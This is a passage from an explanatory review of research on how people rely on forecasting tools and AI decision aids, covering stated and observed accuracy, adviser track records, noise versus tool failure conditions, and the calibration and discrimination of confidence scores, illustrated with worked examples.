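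| Practice | Algorithm's stated error | Had to choose one | Could enter any figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.624 | 0.515 |
| None | 18.4% | 0.476 | 0.469 |
| Saw own errors | 4.9% | 0.481 | 0.435 |
| Saw own errors | 18.4% | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Saw own and algorithm's errors | 4.9% | 0.552 | 0.482 |
| Saw own and algorithm's errors | 18.4% | 0.277 | 0.168 |

Without practice, students who could enter any figure moved about halfway to the algorithm's forecast whichever algorithm they had, and the small difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Students who had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's relied more on the strong algorithm. But in both tasks, unpractised students rated their own forecasts slightly less accurate than the algorithm's, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two algorithms. An error of 18.4% apparently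 meant little to them because they had no idea what their own error would be.

Practice helped students with the weak algorithm. Once they knew their own errors, they cut their reliance on it by more than half. Students with the strong algorithm learned that it was better than they were, yet they relied on it less than unpractised students did when they had to choose one forecast. When they could enter any figure, the difference was smaller and not significant. Tse and colleagues suggest that unpractised students had expected to forecast worse than they actually did. In terms of Gao and Lee's model, practice raised self-confidence, which reduces reliance on good tools as well as bad ones.

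Even after practice, students gave the weak algorithm too much weight. Among those who had seen only their own errors and had to choose one forecast, the average error rose from 6.6% to 7.8% after they saw the algorithm's forecasts. It is less clear that students who could enter any figure gave it too much weight. By the formula for blending the baker's forecast with her model's, someone with an error of 8.1% should give about 16% weight to advice with an error of 18.4%, which is close to the 17% they gave. Their final forecasts were still worse than their initial ones. Perhaps the formula's assumptions didn't hold, or some students changed their forecasts a lot on the wrong stocks, which the average doesn't show.

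### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users of a new tool are often told how accurate it is and then see results for themselves. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) examined how the two together affect trust in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In their first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online predicted whether someone who had been on a speed date would want to see the other person again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer.

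Participants learned that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or received no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 cases with the same predictions, so any difference in trust between the groups came from the stated figure. After 20 cases, they saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its answer and how much they said they trusted it. These effects weakened but persisted after people had seen the model's score. Paying some participants a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no significant difference.

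It was reasonable for people to keep giving the stated figure some weight, because a model that is right 90% of the time in the long run will get 16 or fewer right out of 20 about one time in eight. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that scored only 55%, the stated figure had at most a very small effect afterwards. That was also reasonable, because a model that was really 90% accurate would almost never do so badly. The stated figure still had an effect when the observed score was 100%.

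A third experiment confirmed that observed accuracy affects trust whatever the stated accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that people compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if it had scored higher, unless its score was far below its stated accuracy. The feedback screen showed them both scores, information that the unpractised students in Osaka did not have.

Telling people how accurate a tool is doesn't always change how much they rely on it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this with loan predictions in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. According to the review in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), stated accuracy had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the tool or switched to its answer. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju also explained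 the accuracy figure with familiar analogies, which made it easier to understand but didn't necessarily improve reliance or the joint performance of person and tool.

People may also take any stated accuracy figure as a recommendation, even a low one. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with the help of a model. Stating the model's accuracy raised their trust in it even when the stated figure was only 50%. Explaining the figure as a frequency, such as "right 5 times out of 10", almost removed this effect. Participants had probably taken the percentage as a sign of quality without thinking about what it meant.

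*Beyond Predictions* (2025) asked its participants whether 80% accuracy was low, average or high for their task, and whether an average person could do better. Users can't tell either from the percentage alone. A display could show the tool's record next to the user's own or that of similar people.

### Track record against reputation

A source's reputation, as well as its past results, can affect how much people rely on its advice. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) compared experienced credibility, which rests on a source's past accuracy, with presumed credibility, which rests on its status. Participants forecast stock prices, saw advice and could revise their forecasts. The advice was either labelled as coming from a human source or unlabelled, so applying the results to software involves some guesswork.

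In the first experiment, two groups of business students saw 12 past forecasts beside the actual prices. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.9% for one group and 14.9% for the other. A control group saw only the prices. All three groups then received identical advice on 12 new stocks. Students who had seen the good record moved an average of 42% of the way towards the advice, while those who had seen the bad record moved 18%, the same as the control group.

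Whether the track record seems to have had an effect depends on the measure. Weight on advice, which ignores the direction of a move, showed no significant difference between the three groups (0.44, 0.42 and 0.39).

In the second experiment, other students saw only a label for the source of the advice, with no past results. They moved 47% of the way towards advice from a "well-known financial analyst", 24% towards advice from a "taxi driver" and 40% towards advice with no label. A good track record therefore increased the influence of advice, but high status did not increase it significantly. Low status seemed to reduce it, but the difference from unlabelled advice was not quite statistically significant.

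The control groups differed widely, at 18% and 40%. The 18% group, unlike the 40% group, had just seen how 12 stock prices turned out. This may have made students warier of any forecast, but Önkal and colleagues didn't assign students to the experiments at random, so this is only a guess.

The last two experiments combined a track record with a label, first with 65 students and then with 82 professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice. The shares below leave out cases where people moved away from the advice or overshot it, which made up more than a quarter of the professionals' revisions.

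| Past error | Label | Students moved | Professionals moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | Financial analyst | 46% | 45% |
| 14.9% | Financial analyst | 15% | 36% |
| 2.9% | Taxi driver | 31% | 34% |
| 14.9% | Taxi driver | 16% | 25% |

For the students, only the adviser's track record had a significant effect. For the professionals, both track record and status did, and an analyst with a bad record had about as much influence as a taxi driver with a good one. Önkal and colleagues suggest that professionals were sensitive to an adviser's status because they were conscious of their own. If people treat software in the same way, a well-known vendor's name could partly offset a forecasting tool's poor record, especially among the people most likely to use the tool at work.

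### Limits of an average

A stated accuracy can mislead even a user who understands it. The dispatcher's tool was right 80% of the time overall, but only 52% in the mountains. Showing a separate record for each kind of case would help, as long as each record contains enough cases to be reliable. The tool in *Beyond Predictions* could report its accuracy on decisions about similar individuals in addition to its overall accuracy of 80%.

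The average also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the dispatcher moves to a depot where 60% of deliveries cross the mountains. The tool hasn't changed, but its overall accuracy is now 68%. Her own is 69%, so always following the tool has become slightly worse than always ignoring it. If the display still shows 80%, it will wrongly suggest that following the tool is better.

Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, which are cases not used to train the model. Yin and colleagues point out that these may look very different from the cases users bring. Benchmark scores, which give a model's results on a fixed set of test problems, have the same limitation. The stock-price experiment had this problem on a small scale. The stated errors of 4.9% and 18.4% came from a large test set, but on the ten practice stocks the algorithms' errors were 5.9% and 10.1%. The weak algorithm therefore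 did much better on those stocks than students had been led to expect. Students who saw its practice results relied on it more than those who hadn't, but only when they had to choose one forecast.

Finally, an accuracy figure goes out of date when the tool or the world changes. A software update can make last year's record irrelevant, and so can a new competitor that changes what customers buy. A running record helps, but its designer has to decide how far back it goes. Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. After 20 forecasts at the new level, its average over the last 100 will still be about 76%, so a user could easily miss the change. A record of only the last 20 would show the fall sooner, but chance affects it more. A tool whose accuracy stays at 80% will often get as few as 13 or as many as 19 of 20 right, and a user who reacts to every swing may abandon a good tool after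 an unlucky run.

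## Showing users how hard a case is to predict

A manager can learn from predictability information that next week's sales will be unusually hard to forecast, which an accuracy record doesn't show. But the right response depends on whether the case is hard because chance affects the outcome, because this particular tool handles such cases badly, or because the user would struggle with it alone.

### Noise, failure conditions and difficulty for the person

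*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who wants to buy a luxury home in a city and asks her aunt, an estate agent who knows rural prices, what it would cost. The aunt can offer only a wide price range. The range may be wide because house prices vary a lot, which is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise. In that case another agent couldn't narrow it much, and the buyer should plan for the whole range. Or it may be wide because the aunt has little experience with city homes, which is *epistemic* uncertainty, and then the buyer should look for an agent who has more. In either case, the buyer still doesn't know how good her own guess would be. If she has never bought a home, even her aunt's rough range is probably better than her own guess.

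Noise lowers the accuracy of both the tool and the user, so it doesn't by itself change which one to follow. Suppose that on a quiet route, the tool is right 90% of the time about whether a lorry will arrive on time, and the dispatcher is right 70% of the time. On a second route, chance events reverse one outcome in five, making on-time lorries late or late lorries on time. There, the tool is right 74% of the time and the dispatcher 62%. She should still follow the tool, although she gains less from it, and she should promise customers a wider delivery window.

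With numerical forecasts, noise can even be a reason to rely more on the tool. The formula for blending the baker's forecast with her model's assumed that their errors were independent, but a random swing in demand shifts both errors by the same amount. Suppose her typical error of 20 loaves and the model's of 10 both include an unforeseeable swing of 8. The best weight on the model is then (400 − 64) ÷ (400 − 64 + 100 − 64), or about 0.9 instead of 0.8.

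Whether variation counts as noise depends on the information available. Holstein and colleagues explain that more examples of the same kind can't reduce this noise, called aleatoric uncertainty, but that adding a relevant variable might. A demand model with no data on local events will treat the extra sales during a street festival as random. A shopkeeper who knows about the festival can predict those sales better than the model, so she shouldn't take a high noise estimate as proof that her knowledge is useless.

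A failure condition lowers the tool's accuracy but not necessarily the user's, which is why the experienced dispatcher should trust herself on mountain roads. Other cases are hard for the person but not for the tool. The dispatcher may not be able to keep a route with forty stops in her head, while software can handle it as easily as a route with four.

| Source of difficulty | Tool's accuracy | User's accuracy | Sensible response |
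|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the outcome | Falls | Falls | Keep following whichever source was better, and allow for larger errors |
| Failure condition of the tool | Falls | Stays about the same | Switch to another source if it is now better |
| Difficulty for the person | Stays about the same | Falls | Follow the tool more |

### Learning when a tool fails

Fallon, Blaha and two co-workers tested whether people can use failure conditions to decide when to rely on a tool. This is the visual-search experiment that Blaha and colleagues scored with positive and negative predictive power. Sixteen people searched aerial images for a target. Before each search, they chose between an automated aid that immediately drew an arrow on the image and a slower cue that always pointed the right way.

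The aid was right on 70% of trials. It failed if it had data from only one sensor or if the data were more than 24 hours old. One display showed the age of the data, one showed the number of sensors, one showed both as text, and one showed both as a graphic. Each person completed 143 trials with each display.

The cues were potentially very useful. In Blaha and colleagues' model of the task, a search takes 3 seconds with a correct arrow, 15 seconds with a wrong one and 8 seconds with the slow cue. Always choosing the aid would take an average of 6.6 seconds per search, and always choosing the slow cue would take 8. Someone who chose the aid only when it was going to work would average 4.5 seconds.

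Participants generally chose the appropriate aid more often than the inappropriate one. Positive predictive power was similar with all four displays, and negative predictive power was highest when the display gave only the number of sensors. Adding a second cue therefore didn't clearly improve people's choices. The experiment can't show how much the cues helped overall, because every condition included at least one.

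Participants also overestimated the aid's reliability, which was 70% throughout. One likely reason is that they mostly used it when it worked. Over 100 trials, someone who chooses the aid on all 70 where it succeeds and on 10 of the 30 where it fails will see it succeed about 88% of the time. This doesn't explain why the overestimates were larger with two cues than with one, since the aid's success rate when people chose it was about the same in both cases.

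Overestimating the tool's average accuracy does little harm while the difficulty cues remain on the screen. But a user who moves to a version without the cues may rely on the tool too much.

### How instance-based learning explains this

Blaha and colleagues built a model of how people learn such cues. It uses instance-based learning theory, in which people make decisions by recalling similar experiences instead of following rules. After each search, a simulated user stores the cues she saw, the aid she chose, whether it was reliable and how long the search took. She then makes her next choice in five steps:

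1. Each memory *i* gets an activation, Aᵢ = log Σ t^(−d), where t is the time since each occasion on which she formed or used that memory, and d is 0.5. Recent and frequently used memories are more active. An occasion four times as long ago adds half as much to the sum.
2. Each memory gets a match score, Mᵢ = Aᵢ + the sum of its similarities to the current cues. Similarity runs from 0 for identical values to −1 for the most different ones.
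3. The match scores determine the memories' weights, Pᵢ, which add up to 1. A higher score leads to a greater weight.
4. For each aid, she expects the search time V that minimises Σ Pᵢ × (similarity between V and the remembered time)². Since similarity falls in a straight line with distance, V is the weighted average of the remembered times.
5. She chooses the aid with the shorter expected time, searches, and stores the result as a new memory.

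The simulated user begins with three memories: the aid took 3 seconds with the best cues, the aid took 15 seconds with the worst cues, and the slow cue took 8 seconds with average cues. Suppose the display shows only the age of the data, which ranges from 1 to 36 hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all memories are equally active, that weights are proportional to e^M, and that there is no random variation.

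| Age of data | Weight on the 3-second memory | Weight on the 15-second memory | Expected time with the aid | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.65 | 0.35 | 7.3 seconds | The aid |
| 30 hours | 0.34 | 0.66 | 10.9 seconds | The slow cue |

With only these memories, she would give up on the aid once the data were about 13 hours old, although it works until they are 24 hours old. As she remembers more successful searches with fresh data, the expected time falls and she begins to try the aid on older data. Failures beyond 24 hours then make her less willing to use it on data that old. Her choices come to resemble those of someone who knows the rule, although she never has to work it out.

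The model reproduced participants' average positive predictive power with every display. It also matched their negative predictive power when the display gave both cues, but underestimated it when the display gave only one. Blaha and colleagues suggest this happened because people carried over what they had learned from one display to the next, which the simulated users couldn't do. Like the participants, the simulated users overestimated the aid's reliability. The match is fairly impressive because Blaha and colleagues used the default settings of their modeling software.

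This kind of learning needs quick feedback. In the search task, a wrong arrow disappeared within the trial, so participants knew immediately that the aid had failed. *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that clinicians get no immediate feedback to help them adjust their trust in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease will progress, because these forecasts look months or years ahead. If outcomes arrive that late, designers should tell users the known failure conditions, because users have little chance of discovering them.

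Knowing when a tool is likely to fail can also help people who can't replace it decide when to check it. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied how reliability that varies with context affects how well people detect failures and where they direct their attention. Both matter to a control-room operator who has to leave the automation on but can watch it more closely when a failure is likely.

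### Noisy series and forecast ranges

Noise in past data can affect trust in a forecast even when the tool has allowed for it. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2013), in *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*, ran two experiments in which software gave people a forecast range that they could then change. Participants' stated trust depended on how noisy the past data were and whether they had a trend. Trust was higher when the forecasts came with explanations, and when the ends of the range were presented as the best and worst cases. Adding a single best estimate made no difference to trust.

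People who didn't trust the ranges tended to narrow them, which made the ranges less well calibrated. This is odd, because doubting a forecast is normally a reason to widen its range. The effect on calibration can be large. Suppose a range of 110 to 170 loaves contains actual demand on 90% of days. If the baker narrows it to 125 to 155, it will contain demand on only about 59% of days, assuming demand follows a normal distribution.

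People may take a wide range as a sign of a poor tool. They may also underestimate how wide a range must be to allow for noise. *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* tested the second possibility with 350 MBA students, who forecast data series and gave their own ranges. Compared with ranges from a simple statistical method, the students' ranges changed too little with the amount of randomness in the series. Telling users how noisy a series is could correct this, but only if they don't then narrow the range again.

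### Raw data beside a snowfall forecast

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments at Colorado State University that compared errors caused by noise with errors caused by the tool. The first had 208 students and the second had 163. They had to advise a school whether to close, using the rule that it should close for 6 inches of snow or more. Each student saw ten forecasts from one invented weather service and ten from another. Following the forecasts led to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others, and all of them had to work out the reliability for themselves.

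One of the two services also showed raw data. Icons indicated whether temperature, humidity and air pressure favoured heavy snow, and a map showed whether the wind was carrying the storm towards the school. In the first experiment, the data always supported the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so the errors represented noise that nobody could have foreseen. In the second, the data always matched the actual snowfall. The errors were therefore the software's miscalculations, and a student who read the data perfectly would have caught them.

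| Effect of showing raw data | Errors from noise | Errors from miscalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in each forecast before deciding | Rose | Rose |
| Trust in the service after ten forecasts | No significant change | Rose, mainly at 70% reliability |
| Following the forecast | No significant change | Fell, apparently only at 70% reliability |
| Correct decisions | Fell | No significant change |

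When the raw data could expose errors, students followed the forecast less but made no more correct decisions, so they must have rejected some good forecasts too. Several found the data confusing, and Short hadn't told them how many inches each combination of signs stood for. Two signs of heavy snow meant 4 to 6 inches and three meant 6 to 8, so either could mean exactly 6 inches, the point at which the decision changed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would use a clear warning.

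The drop in correct decisions in the first experiment is also hard to interpret. Each service had its own fixed list of forecasts and outcomes, so the comparison mixes the effect of raw data with the effect of the list. Comparing the two experiments partly avoids this problem, but the differences in accuracy (p = 0.07) and in how often students followed the forecast (p = 0.33) were not significant.

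Students still preferred the service that showed the raw data, by about 78% in the first experiment and 84% in the second. More than half in each experiment thought its forecasts were more accurate, although the two services were equally reliable.

The forecast's distance from the 6-inch threshold influenced reliance most, although the display didn't label it. Students were much more likely to follow a forecast of 1 or 9 inches than one of 6, apparently because they recognised that a small error matters more near the threshold. Distance accounted for 31% of the variation in whether they followed the forecast in the first experiment and 42% in the second, compared with 4% and 9% for reliability and raw data together. Distance accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in how much they said they trusted the tool.

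They were right about the risk, since all the wrong recommendations came from forecasts of 4 to 7 inches. But 8 of the 14 forecasts in that range from the less reliable services still led to the right decision, as did 12 of the 14 from the more reliable ones. So unless the raw data helped, a student who couldn't tell which forecasts were wrong should have followed them all.

Short concludes instead that students with the 70% reliable services followed too many forecasts, about 85% in the first experiment and 82% in the second. Short argues that reliance should be proportional to reliability, so they should have followed only 70%. But someone who follows a random 70% of such forecasts will make the right decision 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who follows them all. When errors came from noise, students who rejected forecasts were mostly relying on the tool too little.

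### Why people reject good forecasts in noisy domains

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation for this kind of under-reliance. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They attribute this to *diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error*, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. A forecast that is off by 2 seems much worse than a perfect one, but a forecast off by 12 seems only slightly worse than one off by 10.

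This can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose an error causes displeasure equal to the square root of its size. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes an average displeasure of only about 1.6. Someone who feels this way about errors will prefer the person.

Noise makes the problem worse because it takes away the algorithm's chance of a near-perfect forecast. *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, describes studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As uncertainty rose, more of them chose their own, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts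 were more likely to be perfect.

In another experiment, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to models with the same average performance and the same expected earnings. This suggests they valued perfection for its own sake. Dietvorst returns to the idea in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (2025), writing in the subtitle that people "prioritize being right" over keeping their expected error small.

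Wanting a near-perfect forecast sometimes makes sense. If a prize goes only to the person who guesses the exact number of sweets in a jar, a guess that misses by 5 is no better than one that misses by 50. But if every unsold loaf costs a baker the same amount, she should care about her average error. Even if only perfect forecasts counted, she would need some reason to think her own were more likely to be perfect than the tool's, and more noise doesn't give her one.

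A representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity. However, it measured how many wrong decisions people would accept from algorithms in areas such as credit scoring, while Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far a forecast was from the true value. Someone may mind the tenth wrongly refused loan as much as the first and still see little difference between a sales forecast that is off by 10 and one that is off by 12.

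### When difficulty increases reliance

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, seem to have found the opposite. They distinguish *diagnostic* tasks, which concern something that is already the case, from *prognostic* tasks, which concern something that hasn't happened yet. Their 258 participants had an AI system's help in finding the best trip plan given factors such as budget, travel time and means of transport (*Data underlying the publication*). Salimzadeh and colleagues varied both the task's complexity (how much information it involved) and the unpredictability of its outcome.

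People relied on the system more when tasks were complex and uncertain, but their reliance was less appropriate. Their trust didn't change. In the studies by Dietvorst and Bharti, by contrast, difficulty reduced reliance.

The two findings probably don't conflict, because they involve different kinds of difficulty. Dietvorst and Bharti made outcomes noisier, so the algorithm was less likely to be exactly right, but people could still hope that their own guess would be. Someone planning a complicated trip, with many combinations of trains, flights and prices to compare, may doubt that she can find a good plan alone. In Gao and Lee's model, lower self-confidence increases reliance even if trust stays the same. That fits what Salimzadeh and colleagues found, although the greater effort of planning a complicated trip could also have increased reliance. They report the result for tasks that were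 both complex and uncertain, so the extra reliance may have had little to do with unpredictability.

The studies also differed in what people could do instead of following the tool. In the studies Chicago Booth described, people compared two ready-made forecasts, so choosing their own took no extra work. A traveller who rejects a proposed plan still has to make another one. Participants in the visual-search experiment had a third option, a cue that was always right, so they could easily decline the aid once they recognised when it failed. In the snowfall task, the only alternative to a forecast was to bet against it.

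None of these studies tested a plain "hard case" label. In most of them, researchers made the task itself harder or noisier and observed what people did. In the visual-search experiment, the cues described when the aid would fail. A dispatcher who sees only a "hard case" label has to decide what it means. She will rely on the tool less if she takes the label as a warning about the tool, and more if she takes it as a warning about her own judgment. If the designer has the data, a display could avoid this ambiguity by stating that accuracy on mountain roads is 52% for the tool and 65% for experienced dispatchers.

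## Confidence scores and ranges for single forecasts

A confidence score, such as "late, 80%", combines capability and predictability information because it depends on the tool's skill and the difficulty of the case. For the dispatcher's tool, good scores would be about 92% on routine roads and 52% in the mountains. She can compare the lower score with her own 65% chance of being right in the mountains, which a plain "hard case" label would not let her do.

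A confidence score doesn't show why a case is uncertain. A score of 60% could come from a weak tool on an easy case or from an excellent tool on a case that depends largely on chance. The cause matters if the dispatcher doesn't know how often she is right on such cases, because chance would lower her own accuracy too.

### Checking whether confidence is calibrated

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right. For example, about 80% of the outputs scored 80% should be right. To check this, a developer groups past outputs by score and counts how many in each group were right. The table below shows this check for 20 cases that *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used to test a tool that predicts people's incomes.

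| Scores in the group | Average score | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Above 70% | 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The match is exact because Ma and colleagues chose the cases to produce it. Ten cases per group would be far too few to test a real tool. If outputs marked 80% were correct only 60% of the time, a sample of ten would still include at least 8 correct outputs about one time in six.

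A tool can pass this check even if its scores don't help users tell which forecasts are more likely to be right. Suppose three tools make identical forecasts for the dispatcher's 100 deliveries but attach different scores to them. The dispatcher knows her own accuracy on each kind of road and assumes the scores are correct. For each delivery, she follows her own forecast or the tool's, whichever she thinks is more likely to be right.

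| Tool | Score on routine roads (right 92% of the time) | Score in the mountains (right 52% of the time) | Calibrated? | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Yes | 80.0% |
| B | 92% | 52% | Yes | 83.9% |
| C | 99% | 70% | No | 80.0% |

Tool A is calibrated because it gives every forecast a score of 80% and is right 80% of the time. But its scores have no *discrimination*, meaning they are no higher for right forecasts than for wrong ones. Tool C's scores discriminate as well as Tool B's, but they are too high, so she wrongly follows it in the mountains. If she learned to discount Tool C's scores, she could do as well as with Tool B. Discounting Tool A's scores would not get her there, because they are all the same.

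The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, averages the gap between score and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. It is 0 for Tools A and B and about 10 percentage points for Tool C. A buyer who looked only at this measure would prefer Tool A to Tool C, even though Tool C's scores are more informative.

A forecasting tool's probabilities can be too high on average and also fail to show which outcomes are more likely. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 forecast how likely learners were to get each step of a task right. Its probabilities were about 33 percentage points too high on average and barely correlated with the results (0.03). More context raised the correlation to 0.10 but also raised the average overestimate to 47 points. The model gave similar forecasts on repeated runs, so a user couldn't have discovered the problem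 by asking twice.

Developers can often correct scores that are consistently too high. Ma and colleagues point out that some simple statistical models produce calibrated scores directly, while neural networks usually need an adjustment afterwards. The adjustment uses cases with known outcomes, so it may stop working if new cases differ from them.

### Whether good scores improve decisions

Showing users an aid's confidence predates today's machine-learning tools. McGuirl and Sarter studied it in 2006 with pilots who had a decision aid for in-flight icing, the build-up of ice on an aircraft.

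*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores with 72 people recruited online. Participants used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 cases with feedback, then predicted 40 more. After each prediction, they could keep their own answer or use the model's. Some had to make this choice without seeing the model's answer. Half saw the model's confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

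People who saw no confidence score used the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. People who saw the score used the answer much more often when the score was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. This happened even when they couldn't see the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues used these choices as their measure of trust, so the result concerns what Lee and See call reliance.

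But the scores didn't make final answers significantly more accurate. On their own, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and people did worse than the model at every confidence level. Someone who doubts a forecast with a score of 55% gains nothing by replacing it with their own, which is even less reliable. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so the score could change few answers.

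Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores would help more if people knew things the model didn't. They had tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from one version of the model, but its accuracy in ordinary testing fell only from 84% to 83%, so people had little to add. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, because only 36 people saw scores and 36 didn't.

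*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) found that confidence scores improved accuracy. The 201 participants identified plants and animals in pictures, then saw possible labels ranked by a model. Those who also saw each label's probability chose correctly 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. Always picking the first label would have been correct 59% of the time, so even the participants who saw probabilities did no better than if they had always followed the model.

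### What happens when scores mislead

If people respond to confidence scores, bad scores should mislead them. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw advice that a simulated AI system gave with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, whereas people working alone in an earlier pilot were right on only about 26%.

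On eight puzzles, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, the advice was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven others, which they call miscalibrated, it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The remaining five had medium confidence.

| | Calibrated cases | Miscalibrated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
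| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias here means how often people who started with a right answer gave it up for wrong advice, compared with how often they kept their answer. Conservatism bias means how often people who started with a wrong answer rejected right advice, compared with how often they accepted it. When right advice came with low confidence, people who started with a wrong answer rejected it about six times as often as they accepted it.

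The experiment shows that people follow a tool's confidence even when it is misleading. It doesn't compare a calibrated tool with a miscalibrated one, because everyone saw cases where the confidence was misleading and cases where it wasn't, all from the same system. A calibrated tool would also produce both, since about one in five of the outputs it marks 80% are wrong. The two sets of cases used different puzzles, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

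Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when its confidence matched the result (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). The level of confidence made a bigger difference, with high-confidence advice rated 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Developers who want good user ratings may therefore have an incentive to inflate a tool's confidence scores.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether users notice such inflation. In the study, 126 people had to say whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 70% of the time. Its confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the system and then did 30 more tasks. They didn't learn which answers were right at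 any stage.

Only 29% of the group with the underconfident system recognised that its scores were too low, and 26% of the group with the overconfident system recognised that its scores were too high. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right. Trust ratings were similar in all three groups, but by Li and colleagues' measure, people adopted the advice 40% of the time when the scores were too low, 57% when they were right on average and 70% when they were too high.

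In a second experiment, another 126 people were in the same three groups but had more help during practice. They read a statement about whether their system's confidence was too low, about right or too high, and received feedback on each answer and on the system's overall accuracy.

| Average confidence | Recognised the problem, without help | Gain in accuracy, without help | Recognised the problem, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
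|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 6.5 points | 76% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | No problem to recognise | 11.9 points | No problem to recognise | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 7.2 points | 74% | 8.0 points |

The help made people much better at recognising bad scores, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions. People with the overconfident system accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often. They trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. They apparently didn't distinguish inflated scores from bad answers. It might have helped to tell them to subtract ten points from every score.

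About a quarter of the people who read that their system's scores were wrong still didn't report it afterwards. Feedback from ten cases couldn't have made the problem obvious, because a tool that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about one time in three. Seven right answers are therefore consistent with an average score of 80%.

For the middle group, Li and colleagues calibrated confidence only on average. They matched the average score to the system's overall accuracy and let individual scores vary by up to 15 points either way, so answers marked 80% didn't have to be right more often than those marked 60%. The experiment therefore tests the general level of the scores better than their ability to separate good advice from bad.

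Making a system seem more confident than it is may sometimes improve people's accuracy, as Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in work cited by Fregosi and colleagues. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, as the students in Gao and Lee's study did with demand forecasts. But in Li and colleagues' study, an overconfident system helped people less than one whose scores were right on average. Exaggerating confidence is also a risky way to correct under-reliance, because users who discover the exaggeration may stop trusting the forecasts themselves.

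### Comparing the tool's chances with the user's

Even perfect confidence scores can lead to bad decisions if the user misjudges her own accuracy. Suppose a tool gives its forecast for a delivery a 70% chance of being right, and the dispatcher's own forecast has a 65% chance. She should follow the tool. But if she thinks her chance is 80%, she will reject the tool's forecast, and a more accurate score won't change her mind.

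Ma and colleagues found in a small study that people's confidence in their own income predictions had no reliable relation to their accuracy. They therefore built a system that estimates a person's chance of being right on each case. It works as follows:

1. The person predicts 20 cases without help.
2. The system fits a set of if–then rules to her answers, such as a rule that people with few years of education earn less than $50,000. She can correct the rules if they don't match how she thinks.
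3. For a new case, the system finds the ten most similar cases with known outcomes and uses the rules to work out what she would have predicted for each.
4. It gives each similar case a weight, w = 2 ÷ (2 + d), where d measures how much it differs from the new one.
5. Her estimated chance of being right is the average of w × (1 if the rules give the right answer, 0 if not) + (1 − w) × 0.5.

If the rules are right about eight of the ten cases and all ten are identical to the new one, the estimate is 80%. If all ten are instead at a distance of 2, each weight is 0.5 and the estimate drops to 65%. The less similar the cases are, the closer the estimate gets to 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss.

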